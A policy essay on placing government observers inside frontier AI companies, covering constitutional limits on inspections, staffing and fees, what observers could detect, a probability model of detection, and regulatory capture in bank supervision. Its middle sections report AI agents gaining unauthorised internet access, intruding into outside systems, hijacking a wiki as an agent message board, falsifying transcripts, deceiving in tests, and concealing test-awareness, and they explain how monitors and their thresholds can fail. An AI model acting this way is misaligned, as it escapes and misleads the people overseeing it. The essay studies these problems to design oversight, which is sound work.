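The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that they are subject to inspection and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

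In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court read this exception narrowly. A city rule required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules.

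AI developers would argue that they resemble hotels, since few laws deal specifically with how they train models. The government would reply that an AI model, unlike a hotel register, could help someone make a biological weapon. The Court considered in *Patel* whether the business was inherently dangerous, so the government would have a reasonable argument, but the result is uncertain.

It would also have to show that surprise was necessary. An engineer can delete a log in seconds, which favours inspection without warning. But if Congress required companies to keep tamper-proof records, a few days' delay while a judge heard an objection would do less harm. Delay matters most when a model is currently doing something dangerous, and emergency powers could cover that case separately.

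A careful law would therefore list the systems, records and types of meeting that an observer could see, and allow what the observer learns to be used only for safety. It would let a company quickly take a disputed request to a judge. These limits would make the law easier to defend, but each would also give the company another point to contest. Private verifiers would not entirely avoid the problem, because courts can treat a private person who searches on the government's instructions as an agent of the government.

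### A condition of a licence or a general duty

One way for Congress to give observers access would be to require every frontier developer to admit them, with fines for those that refused. A company could then refuse, wait for the fine and challenge it in court while it continued training.

Congress could instead make access a condition of permission to train. A company that refused the observer would have no licence, so its training would be illegal. Nuclear plants work this way, and Wills' prohibition on unsupervised training would have the same effect. The burden of delay would shift to the company, which would have billions of dollars' worth of computers standing idle until it admitted the observer.

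Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not build or operate a frontier model without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but isn't one, because the bill does not provide for the under secretary to refuse a company that files properly. Giving verifiers access is a separate duty with its own fines.

Licence conditions have limits too. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. An official who sits in an AI company's offices all year would be a larger intrusion. But the Court added that the government can generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence, if they are related to the risk and roughly proportionate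 to it. Watching training runs would fit that description better than attending every board meeting.

Licensing would require the government to decide who may build a frontier model, and a new company might find it harder to get permission than one with an established legal department.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law limits what observers can repeat more than what they can see. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and agencies can refuse requests from the public for confidential business information. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports to the government from such requests altogether.

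The Constitution also protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the government used and disclosed its research data. The Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation if it broke a promise to keep the data secret, but not for data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. Congress should therefore decide before the first observer arrives which findings will be public, because the government might have to compensate companies if it changed the terms later.

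### How many observers, and at what pay

Six companies signed the White House accord in September. Six observers at each, the same number that METR placed at Anthropic and Apollo Research placed at OpenAI, would fill 36 posts. If the agency employs three people for every two posts to cover holidays, illness, training and rotation between companies, it needs 54 people.

Six observers is a small team for the task. A training run continues day and night, and keeping one observer on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That would leave fewer than two people to read safety tests, question staff and check internal use. The team would do better to work ordinary hours and rely on automatic alerts at night.

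Teams the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014 would require 135 to 180 people, with the same allowance for cover. Every version also needs specialists at headquarters, computers to repeat tests and lawyers to handle disputes over access.

Money would not be the main difficulty. The 54 people would cost $21.6 million a year at $400,000 each, including benefits and equipment, or $54 million at $1 million each. Six companies that just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for very large developers would together spend about $20 billion a year on AI, so even the higher figure would be less than 0.3% of their spending.

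Hiring observers would be harder. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much, including shares. Congress has let bank regulators set their own pay scales and could let the observers' agency do the same. The agency still could not match OpenAI's pay, but Wills thinks some talented people would accept less in return for serving the public and having authority over important decisions. Observers who could only write reports would have less of that authority.

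Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' education in return for years of service, as intelligence agencies already do. That would help in the 2030s but not next year. The government could start faster by borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, although security clearances can take months.

Rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further, since many of the best candidates have worked at an AI company. Verifiers face the same problem. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post by ethanelasky (2026), lists conditions under discussion for licensing them, including waiting periods for former employees of AI companies, a ban on money from funders connected to those companies, and a requirement that verifiers be for-profit organisations. The post, which relies on accounts from people involved in writing bills, warns that these conditions might exclude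 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire. The law could then shut out the organisations with the most experience of working inside AI companies.

### Who would pay

Taxpayers could easily afford 54 salaries, but Congress could cut the posts in any annual budget. Fees on developers would be a more secure source of funding. Nuclear plants and banks already pay for their supervision this way. Because the money goes to an agency, the firm cannot choose a friendlier inspector or withhold payment after a bad report, which would answer most of LawAI's objection.

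The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only the cost of running the register of developers, so Congress would have to extend it to pay for observers.

Nguyen and colleagues would use no industry money to write safety standards, because whoever pays for the standards may influence them. AI companies would instead pay for shared testing tools. They would also promise funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

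The law would have to set fees by a formula, such as a share of each company's spending on computing power, to avoid the lobbying that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly charges encourage.

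## What an observer could and could not detect about model development

Even with full legal access, observers could establish what people at an AI company did much more easily than how its models tend to behave. If people skip a safety test, for example, there are usually records and witnesses. But nobody, including a model's developers, can yet reliably measure how it tends to behave, so working inside the company would mainly help observers learn what people did.

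The table gives a rough judgement for nine kinds of fact.

| Fact | Evidence inside the company | What presence adds to remote reports | How sure an observer could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and size of large training runs | Job schedules, chip counts, electricity use, cloud bills | Little, if the agency already receives the records | High at declared sites |
| Pace of capability gains | Test results for successive checkpoints | Early word of surprising results | High that a gain happened, moderate about its size |
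| Internal deployment | Access lists, usage logs, lists of monitored jobs | A view of how staff really use the model | High about who uses it, moderate about what for |
| Skipped or rushed tests | Test logs, deadlines, safety documents | Staff accounts of what they left out and why | High for skipped tests, moderate for rushed ones |
| Security lapses | Access records, system settings, results of attack exercises | A view of everyday habits | Moderate |
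| Incidents | Alerts, transcripts, internal reports | Days or weeks of warning | High if the company has noticed the incident, otherwise low |
| Pressure on safety staff | Messages, meeting notes, staffing changes, interviews | A great deal | Moderate |
| Hidden loyalties trained into a model | Weights, training data, records of who changed them | Interviews with people who handled the data | Low to moderate |
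| A model's own deceptive tendencies | Tests, written reasoning, the model's internal activity | Almost nothing beyond access to the model | Low |

### Training runs and capability gains

A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so it shows up in job schedules, electricity use and cloud bills. An observer can estimate its size by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can do per second, the share of that capacity in use and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company reported a tenth of that, its electricity use would not match the reported figure.

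An agency could do this calculation from its own offices if it had the records. Having an observer on site helps more with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use on a bill. Someone at the company has to explain to the observer which jobs changed the weights.

Computing is also only part of what makes a model more capable. Developers use the term "effective compute" for the amount of computing a model would have needed to perform as well with a fixed set of algorithms. If a company triples its computing and its new algorithms are four times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. An observer could check the tripling against the bills, but would have to trust the company's figure for the algorithms or repeat its experiments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)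 says the reviewers received estimates of this kind but could not directly verify them.

Capability gains usually show up first in tests of checkpoints. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had reached that conclusion the same day, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An observer would therefore have learned of the formal finding no earlier than the public, but might have seen the test results that led to it. The observer would have had a longer lead over the public on the better model that OpenAI was already using internally when it released GPT-6 Astra.

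Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone spent far more on running it, for example by sampling 1,000 attempts and taking the most common answer. An observer could therefore be fairly sure that a model had improved without knowing the full extent of its abilities.

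### Internal use, tests and security

AI companies now rely mainly on automated monitors to oversee the agents they use internally. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about these monitors for embedded evaluators to check, including that they cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that they can be trusted.

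An observer could check the company's claim about how much it monitors by comparing a list of running jobs with a list of monitored ones. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored all training and use in which models had access to tools.

This gap mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems, but this monitoring was not running at the time. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this conclusion. An observer with the two lists could have found the gap without understanding anything about how the models work, although recognizing the danger would have taken some foresight.

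Skipped tests are also fairly easy to find if the company has published a list of the tests it promises to run. The observer can look for the results of each test and check their dates. A rushed test is harder to prove because nobody has agreed how long such tests should take. The people who ran it may know that they had two days for work that normally takes two weeks, but they are unlikely to put that in a report to the government.

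Better safety documentation would give observers more to check. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An observer could compare each document with the test logs and ask whether anyone had changed the training plan because of it. OpenAI says that full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, are still an aspiration.

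On security, an observer could check who has access to the weights, whether staff follow the rules and whether engineers have fixed known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company found weaknesses in its own containment by using its strongest models to attack it. An observer could ask for the full list and check each repair. That would provide good evidence about whether the known weaknesses were fixed, but much less about any weaknesses the attacks missed.

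### Incidents and the staff who know about them

Companies often know about an incident well before they disclose it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a model that had taken over a wiki page and used it as a message board for AI agents. OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack at the time, and has since started working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. An observer with access to internal incident reports could have told the government about the hijacking during those weeks.

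Early access also helps preserve evidence. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. An observer present in July could have asked OpenAI to keep the model available.

Henry recounts that METR found the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications. Observers therefore need records that the models cannot edit, and it is easier to insist on them before an incident than to reconstruct events afterwards.

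Being on site helps an observer most with facts like pressure on safety staff. A manager might tell a team to stop raising an objection, or move its best engineer to a product that is running late. The company's written reports are unlikely to mention either, but an observer who knows the team can notice that the engineer has gone and ask why. At Newport News, workers reported the faulty welds, which a Navy office at the yard had not found.

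One unhappy employee's account can be wrong, and safety staff can lose an argument for good reasons. The observer would need to compare several accounts with messages and meeting notes. Even then, the observer may not be able to tell whether managers suppressed a warning or considered it and disagreed.

### What inside evidence added in METR's 2025 review

METR's review gives an unusually detailed account of what an outsider can learn by asking questions. Anthropic had concluded in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Starting on 20 August 2025, METR read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples of test data. It published its review on 28 October.

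METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement depended on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model directly on the content of its chain of thought, for example by penalising it for reasoning about deception. A model penalised this way may stop writing about deception without becoming more honest, which would make its chain of thought poor evidence.

Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems not to have looked closely enough until an outsider asked, though there is no sign that its first answer was dishonest. A regulator who received only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

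The reviewers also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's official answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR managed to interview only one person before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. METR also asked whether anyone had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report, and had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it had received no relevant complaints.

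METR still agreed with the overall verdict that the risk was very low. An early draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier issues. The inside evidence mostly improved the argument and gave readers more reason to trust it.

The reviewers worked through documents, a shared Slack channel and calls, so their experience is better evidence for giving observers a right to ask follow-up questions than for placing them on site. An on-site observer might have found it easier to arrange a second and third interview.

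### Hidden loyalties

Someone could train a model to favour a person or organisation without telling its users. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, distinguish three kinds of hidden objective. A model may have a systematic ideological bias, a backdoor that makes it behave differently when a particular trigger appears, or a secret loyalty that leads it to advance someone's interests whenever it gets the chance.

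In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. This is a good reason to give observers such access, but it does not show that the access is enough. METR was unsurprised that auditors had caught the behaviours in trials of this kind, because those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. It doubted that the results were much evidence about whether auditors would catch subtler or rarer ones.

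Planting a loyalty in a model also requires someone to choose the training data or approve a change to the training process. An observer could examine records of those decisions and interview the people who made them. This might work better than testing the finished model, particularly if only a few people had permission to make such changes. But it would not help if the loyalty came from outside data and nobody at the company knew about it.

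A state observer might also be reluctant to look for some loyalties in a model. Dillingham and colleagues note that the American institutions now able to evaluate frontier models are in the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. An observer programme run by the Commerce Department would have the same problem, however skilled its staff. Dillingham and colleagues propose that Congress create its own technical team to test for loyalty to the president.

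### A model's own deceptive tendencies

A deceptive tendency can arise during training without anyone planting it. There may then be no decision for an observer to discover and no employee who knows about the tendency, so the evidence has to come from the model.

Developers mostly look at a model's behavior in tests and its chain of thought, and both kinds of evidence may be getting weaker. In Anthropic's statement of 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

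Researchers try to get around this with interpretability tools, which examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool with two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a short text, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about what the model was computing.

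Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. That improves on the earlier experiment, but the observer still needs access to the model's internal activity.

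Training rewards the text only for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Some of Anthropic's monitors now use tools that translate internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

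Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar move a year earlier, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Britain's AISI reached a compatible conclusion about monitoring in general. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems*, which it published on 2 December 2026, describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Observers would have to examine a model with the same imperfect tools the company uses. Running those tools independently and choosing their own test questions would have some value, but sitting near the researchers would not show them what is happening inside the model.

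An observer also could not rule out deception by finding none in a sample of transcripts. If an observer reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no deception, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At a company that runs a million sessions a day, up to 1,000 of them could still involve deception. If the observer would recognise only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 2,000. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are complete and accurate, which the Hugging Face transcripts were not.

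### The detection chain

Finding evidence does not prevent harm unless someone acts on it. An observer first needs access to the evidence, and then has to recognise what it means. The observer must report it to a body with authority, and that body must act in time. If *A*, *R*, *P* and *S* stand for access, recognition, reporting and action, the chance that all four happen is:

P(*A*) × P(*R* given *A*) × P(*P* given *A* and *R*) × P(*S* given *A*, *R* and *P*)

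Each probability depends on the earlier steps having succeeded. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, but suppose, as an invented example, that they are 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Although none is below 0.5, their product is 0.168, so the arrangement would deal with only about 17% of problems.

| Link | Example value | Remedies that would raise it | Total if this link alone became certain |
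|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.8 | Legal rights of access, penalties for refusal, records that nobody can alter | 0.21 |
| Recognition | 0.5 | Specialist staff, automated tools, interviews, longer postings | 0.34 |
| Reporting | 0.7 | A duty to report, a direct line to the agency, rotation of staff | 0.24 |
| Action | 0.6 | Deadlines for decisions, emergency powers, agreed conditions for a halt | 0.28 |

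Perfect access would raise the total only from 17% to 21%, while moderate improvements to all four values, bringing them to 0.9, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.8, would raise it to about 49%. A law that focused only on access rights would therefore be a poor use of effort unless access was the lowest of the four values.

The step most likely to fail depends on the kind of fact. An observer might recognise a skipped test 90% of the time, which would raise the overall probability in the original example to 30%. If the chance of recognising a model's tendency to deceive were 10%, the overall probability would be about 3%. Past failures also occurred at different steps, mainly recognition at Davis-Besse and action at Silicon Valley Bank.

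A continuously present observer gets several chances to catch a problem that lasts for months, which the simple product leaves out. Five independent chances of 17% each would give about a 60% chance of catching it at least once. But the chances are seldom independent, because someone who accepts an innocent explanation in January will probably accept it again in February. A new observer, or one with different training, may therefore add more than another month from the same person.

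The links also affect one another. An observer whose last three reports led to nothing may not bother to write a fourth. But an agency that acts on every report will encourage observers to send weak ones, and may then be unable to tell which are urgent.

### Two events at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 25 September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

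An observer who received the same alerts as the reviewers would have known about the event within 20 minutes, five days before the public. The observer would also have known five days before the government if officials learned of it from the public notice, though OpenAI may have told them privately. Those five days could have mattered a great deal if the model had reached something dangerous or the company had been slow to respond.

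In this case, OpenAI's own system detected the problem and its staff stopped the work, so the observer would have added little. The observer could have been more useful during the pause, by checking that every covered job had stopped. Before training restarted, the observer could also have asked for evidence that the new safeguards worked. OpenAI published its detailed account of the new containment on 23 October, about three weeks after the restart.

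An observer would have had a similar advantage during an earlier pause. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. An observer inside the company would have known when the two-week pause began and could have heard whether staff thought it was long enough.

The other event was OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

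An observer would probably have seen the bad results as they arrived, and could have watched the company decide how to respond. Without the test dates, it is impossible to say how long before 28 September this would have been. The observer could also have learned whether employees were already using the model, and whether they stopped. A cancelled release does not end internal use, and OpenAI now requires a separate review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

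The observer would have been less certain about the model itself. A bad result on an alignment test is fairly good evidence of a problem, but if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, neither the observer nor OpenAI could have been sure whether it was honest or had recognised the test.

These two cases also make OpenAI's internal controls look better than they may be, because in both, the company found the problem and stopped. An observer would be most valuable when a company notices a problem and carries on, or does not notice it. Such cases are less likely to become public, so the public record cannot show how often an observer would have caught one.

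### Too much work for people to read

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in October. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

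No team of observers could read all of the code. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each used to contribute 100 lines a day and now contribute 4,500. A careful reader covering 300 lines an hour would read 2,400 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 1,875 people. A team of six could read about 0.3% of it.

Observers would therefore need automated tools to choose what they read. OpenAI described such a system in August. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as unauthorised access or data theft. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

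Even a good detector produces many false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose ten of a million sessions in a day involve serious misconduct. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions would produce 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Companies therefore use several stages of screening, and whoever designs the later stages decides which alerts a person sees.

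Observers must ask who controls the monitoring tools. The company usually builds the monitors, sets their thresholds and pays to run them. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often base monitors on their own internal models, which could share a weakness with the model being monitored. Observers who see only the alerts that pass the company's filters are in much the same position as bank examiners who read only the bank's own risk reports.

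An agency could run its own monitors, but this would be expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If a company spent $1 billion a year on that activity, full monitoring would cost about $200 million, several times the cost of a small observer staff for the whole industry. Checking a random sample with independent tools would be much cheaper and would give some idea of what the company's monitors miss.

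Observers could also test the company's monitors with known examples of misconduct and count how many they catch. METR recommended that Anthropic do this with incidents that people had identified or with models deliberately trained to misbehave. The examples have to resemble the behaviour the monitors are meant to find. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of examples but decided, after talking to the company's researchers, that the collection did not match that behaviour closely enough to be informative.

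The agency should keep its own copy of the alert history and of every change to the thresholds. Otherwise an observer might see the number of alerts fall by half and have no way to tell whether the model had improved or someone had made the detector less sensitive.

### Other sites

Much of the evidence is outside the company's offices. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in an outside organisation's test environment, which was misconfigured to allow internet access. In August, Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has since developed practices for third-party evaluators.

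An observer at Anthropic's headquarters could have read any logs Anthropic received from these tests, but would have had no right to inspect the other organisations' systems. A law could extend access rights to contractors that handle unreleased models. Observing a foreign government's testing body would require that government's agreement.

Developers often train models on computers rented from cloud providers. The developer knows what it is training, but the provider may not. The provider does know how many chips the developer uses, for how long and with how much electricity. An agency that received both sets of records could check one against the other. It would probably learn more this way than from a permanent observer in the data centre, who would mostly see rows of identical machines.

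Physical visits would still help to confirm that the machines in the records exist and that the records are complete. Stein and colleagues conclude that checking AI companies' claims requires access to their facilities and security systems as well as their models. They roughly estimate that investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of staff. A dozen is twice the size of the teams that METR and Apollo Research have placed at AI companies.

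Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a more technical kind of inspection. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock. Inspectors could then establish how a company had trained a model even if no observer had been present. The scheme would require changes to the chips' software and cooperation along the supply chain, and it would not show whether the resulting model was honest.

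Data centres abroad are harder to inspect because an American observer has no right to enter one without the host country's consent. As a condition of a licence, the United States could require an American developer to keep complete records of its foreign training runs and produce them at home. The agency could then compare those records with the cloud provider's bills. It would have much less leverage over a foreign developer using a foreign data centre, and would need an agreement with that developer's government to inspect either one.

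## How observers come to side with the firm, and what prevents it

An observer can understand a problem and still play it down. *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), by a former investment banker who taught finance at Columbia University, describes a "weak form" of regulatory capture in which a regulator has rules that companies dislike but does not enforce them strictly. This kind of capture has at least five causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

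### Five routes to capture

Observers depend on the firm to explain what they are looking at. In 1979 Beim began building a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked to send a team to learn about them. Beim spent several hours explaining swaps, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding. A bank has to hand over data on request, but the people who know what the data mean can choose how much to explain. Beim thinks examiners are deferential partly because bankers give them only the facts if they are confrontational.

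Daily contact also leads observers to side with the firm, without any calculation on their part. Most people find it unpleasant to accuse someone they will see at work the next morning.

An observer may also hope for a job at the firm. Beim believes that bright mid-career regulators "all harbor some hope" of one, because large banks pay more than the government.

Sometimes an observer is willing to confront the firm but the agency is not. A manager who wants to avoid conflict can promote staff who keep their findings mild, or rewrite the findings of those who don't.

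Finally, the observer may sincerely agree with the firm. Observers who trained in the same places and read the same research as the firm's staff tend to worry about the same risks and overlook the same ones. This cause is the hardest to detect, because the observer is being honest and may be right.

Each route predicts a different pattern.

| Route | When observers should be softest | What should make oversight tougher |
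|---|---|---|
| Dependence for information | When the business is new or hard to understand | Better training and sources outside the firm |
| Daily social ties | Late in a posting | A newcomer |
| Hope of a later job | When the industry is hiring, and among staff with the best prospects | A ban on taking such jobs |
| Superiors who prefer quiet | Not in first drafts, but in what the agency finally sends | A way for findings to get past the manager |
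| Shared beliefs | From the first day, whatever the pay | Someone with a different background |

### Beim's report on the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked Beim to work out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of the bank's senior staff and interviewed dozens of employees. He could ask anyone anything, since the report was supposed to stay secret. It became public in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released hundreds of documents, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

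The report found that supervisors' "excessive deference to banks" had made them less forceful. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* reported that examiners based inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and layers of review weakened what they wrote. Beim told ProPublica that officials had noticed risks building before the crisis and given long presentations about them, but that no meeting ended with a decision to act.

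One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. In three weeks, a supervisor is more likely to have learned from colleagues how their office treats a bank than to have made friends at the bank.

Beim found no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He recommended hiring experts who would challenge accepted views, even if some had "disruptive personalities", and grading staff on their willingness to contradict their managers.

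### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of helping banks follow regulations, looked like the kind of expert Beim had in mind. She joined the New York Fed on 31 October 2011, when it was placing specialists inside the largest banks, and it assigned her to Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw, she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts in September 2014.

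Michael Silva led the team at Goldman. He was a New York Fed veteran who had helped with Beim's report but had never been an examiner. On the recordings he does not sound fond of the bank. He told his staff how disappointed he had been in 2008, when Goldman's executives at first refused to help save the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

On Friday 6 January 2012, Goldman emailed the team about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. The deal closed that Sunday. For a fee that Silva put at $40 million, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then give them back. This reduced the capital Santander needed, so it could announce six months early that it had met a European requirement. Silva disliked the deal, but he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the counsel did not want the Fed to claim powers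 it lacked. The next day, before a meeting with Goldman, Silva told his team that the deal was "legal but shady" and that he wanted to keep the bank nervous, but he did not mention the counsel's warning.

Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* quotes the message he suggested giving the bank, which began "Don't mistake our inquisitiveness". This was timid but not foolish, since the team knew about the deal only because Goldman had mentioned it. The examiners discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything, but the recordings do not make clear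 whether they sent it.

Segarra examined whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Fed guidance required. After nearly seven months, she concluded that it did not. The executive in charge of conflicts had told her that Goldman had no definition of a conflict of interest. According to Segarra and another examiner, the specialists assigned to other banks agreed with her conclusion at a review in April 2012.

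In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva and his deputy spent 40 minutes trying to persuade Segarra to write that Goldman had a policy that needed major improvement. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. A week later Silva fired her. He said the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's".

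New York Fed (2014) rejected Segarra's allegations and said the Fed had dismissed her purely for her performance. It noted that she had no earlier experience as an examiner and had asked for $7 million to settle her lawsuit. It also said that senior colleagues had taken her concerns about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy seriously and reported them to their superiors. A judge had dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whose account was right, and Segarra was appealing. Goldman said it had long had a "comprehensive approach" to conflicts and that Segarra had applied to work there three times. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code of conduct would not meet the Fed's guidance.

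The reason for Segarra's dismissal remains in dispute, because some colleagues found her abrasive and she sometimes interrupts people on the recordings. It is clearer that her managers wanted her to change her finding before she submitted it, and Silva told her that the Fed's lawyers had already decided Goldman had a policy. Pressure from above explains this better than friendship with Goldman does.

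Beim put more weight on career prospects. Silva left for GE Capital in 2013, and Beim asked how Silva could not have had the possibility of such a job in the back of his mind. But a later job at a different company is weak evidence of why someone gave way in 2012.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The recordings come from one team at one bank. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a controlled test of what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. Factories could buy an audit report for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors were not taking them.

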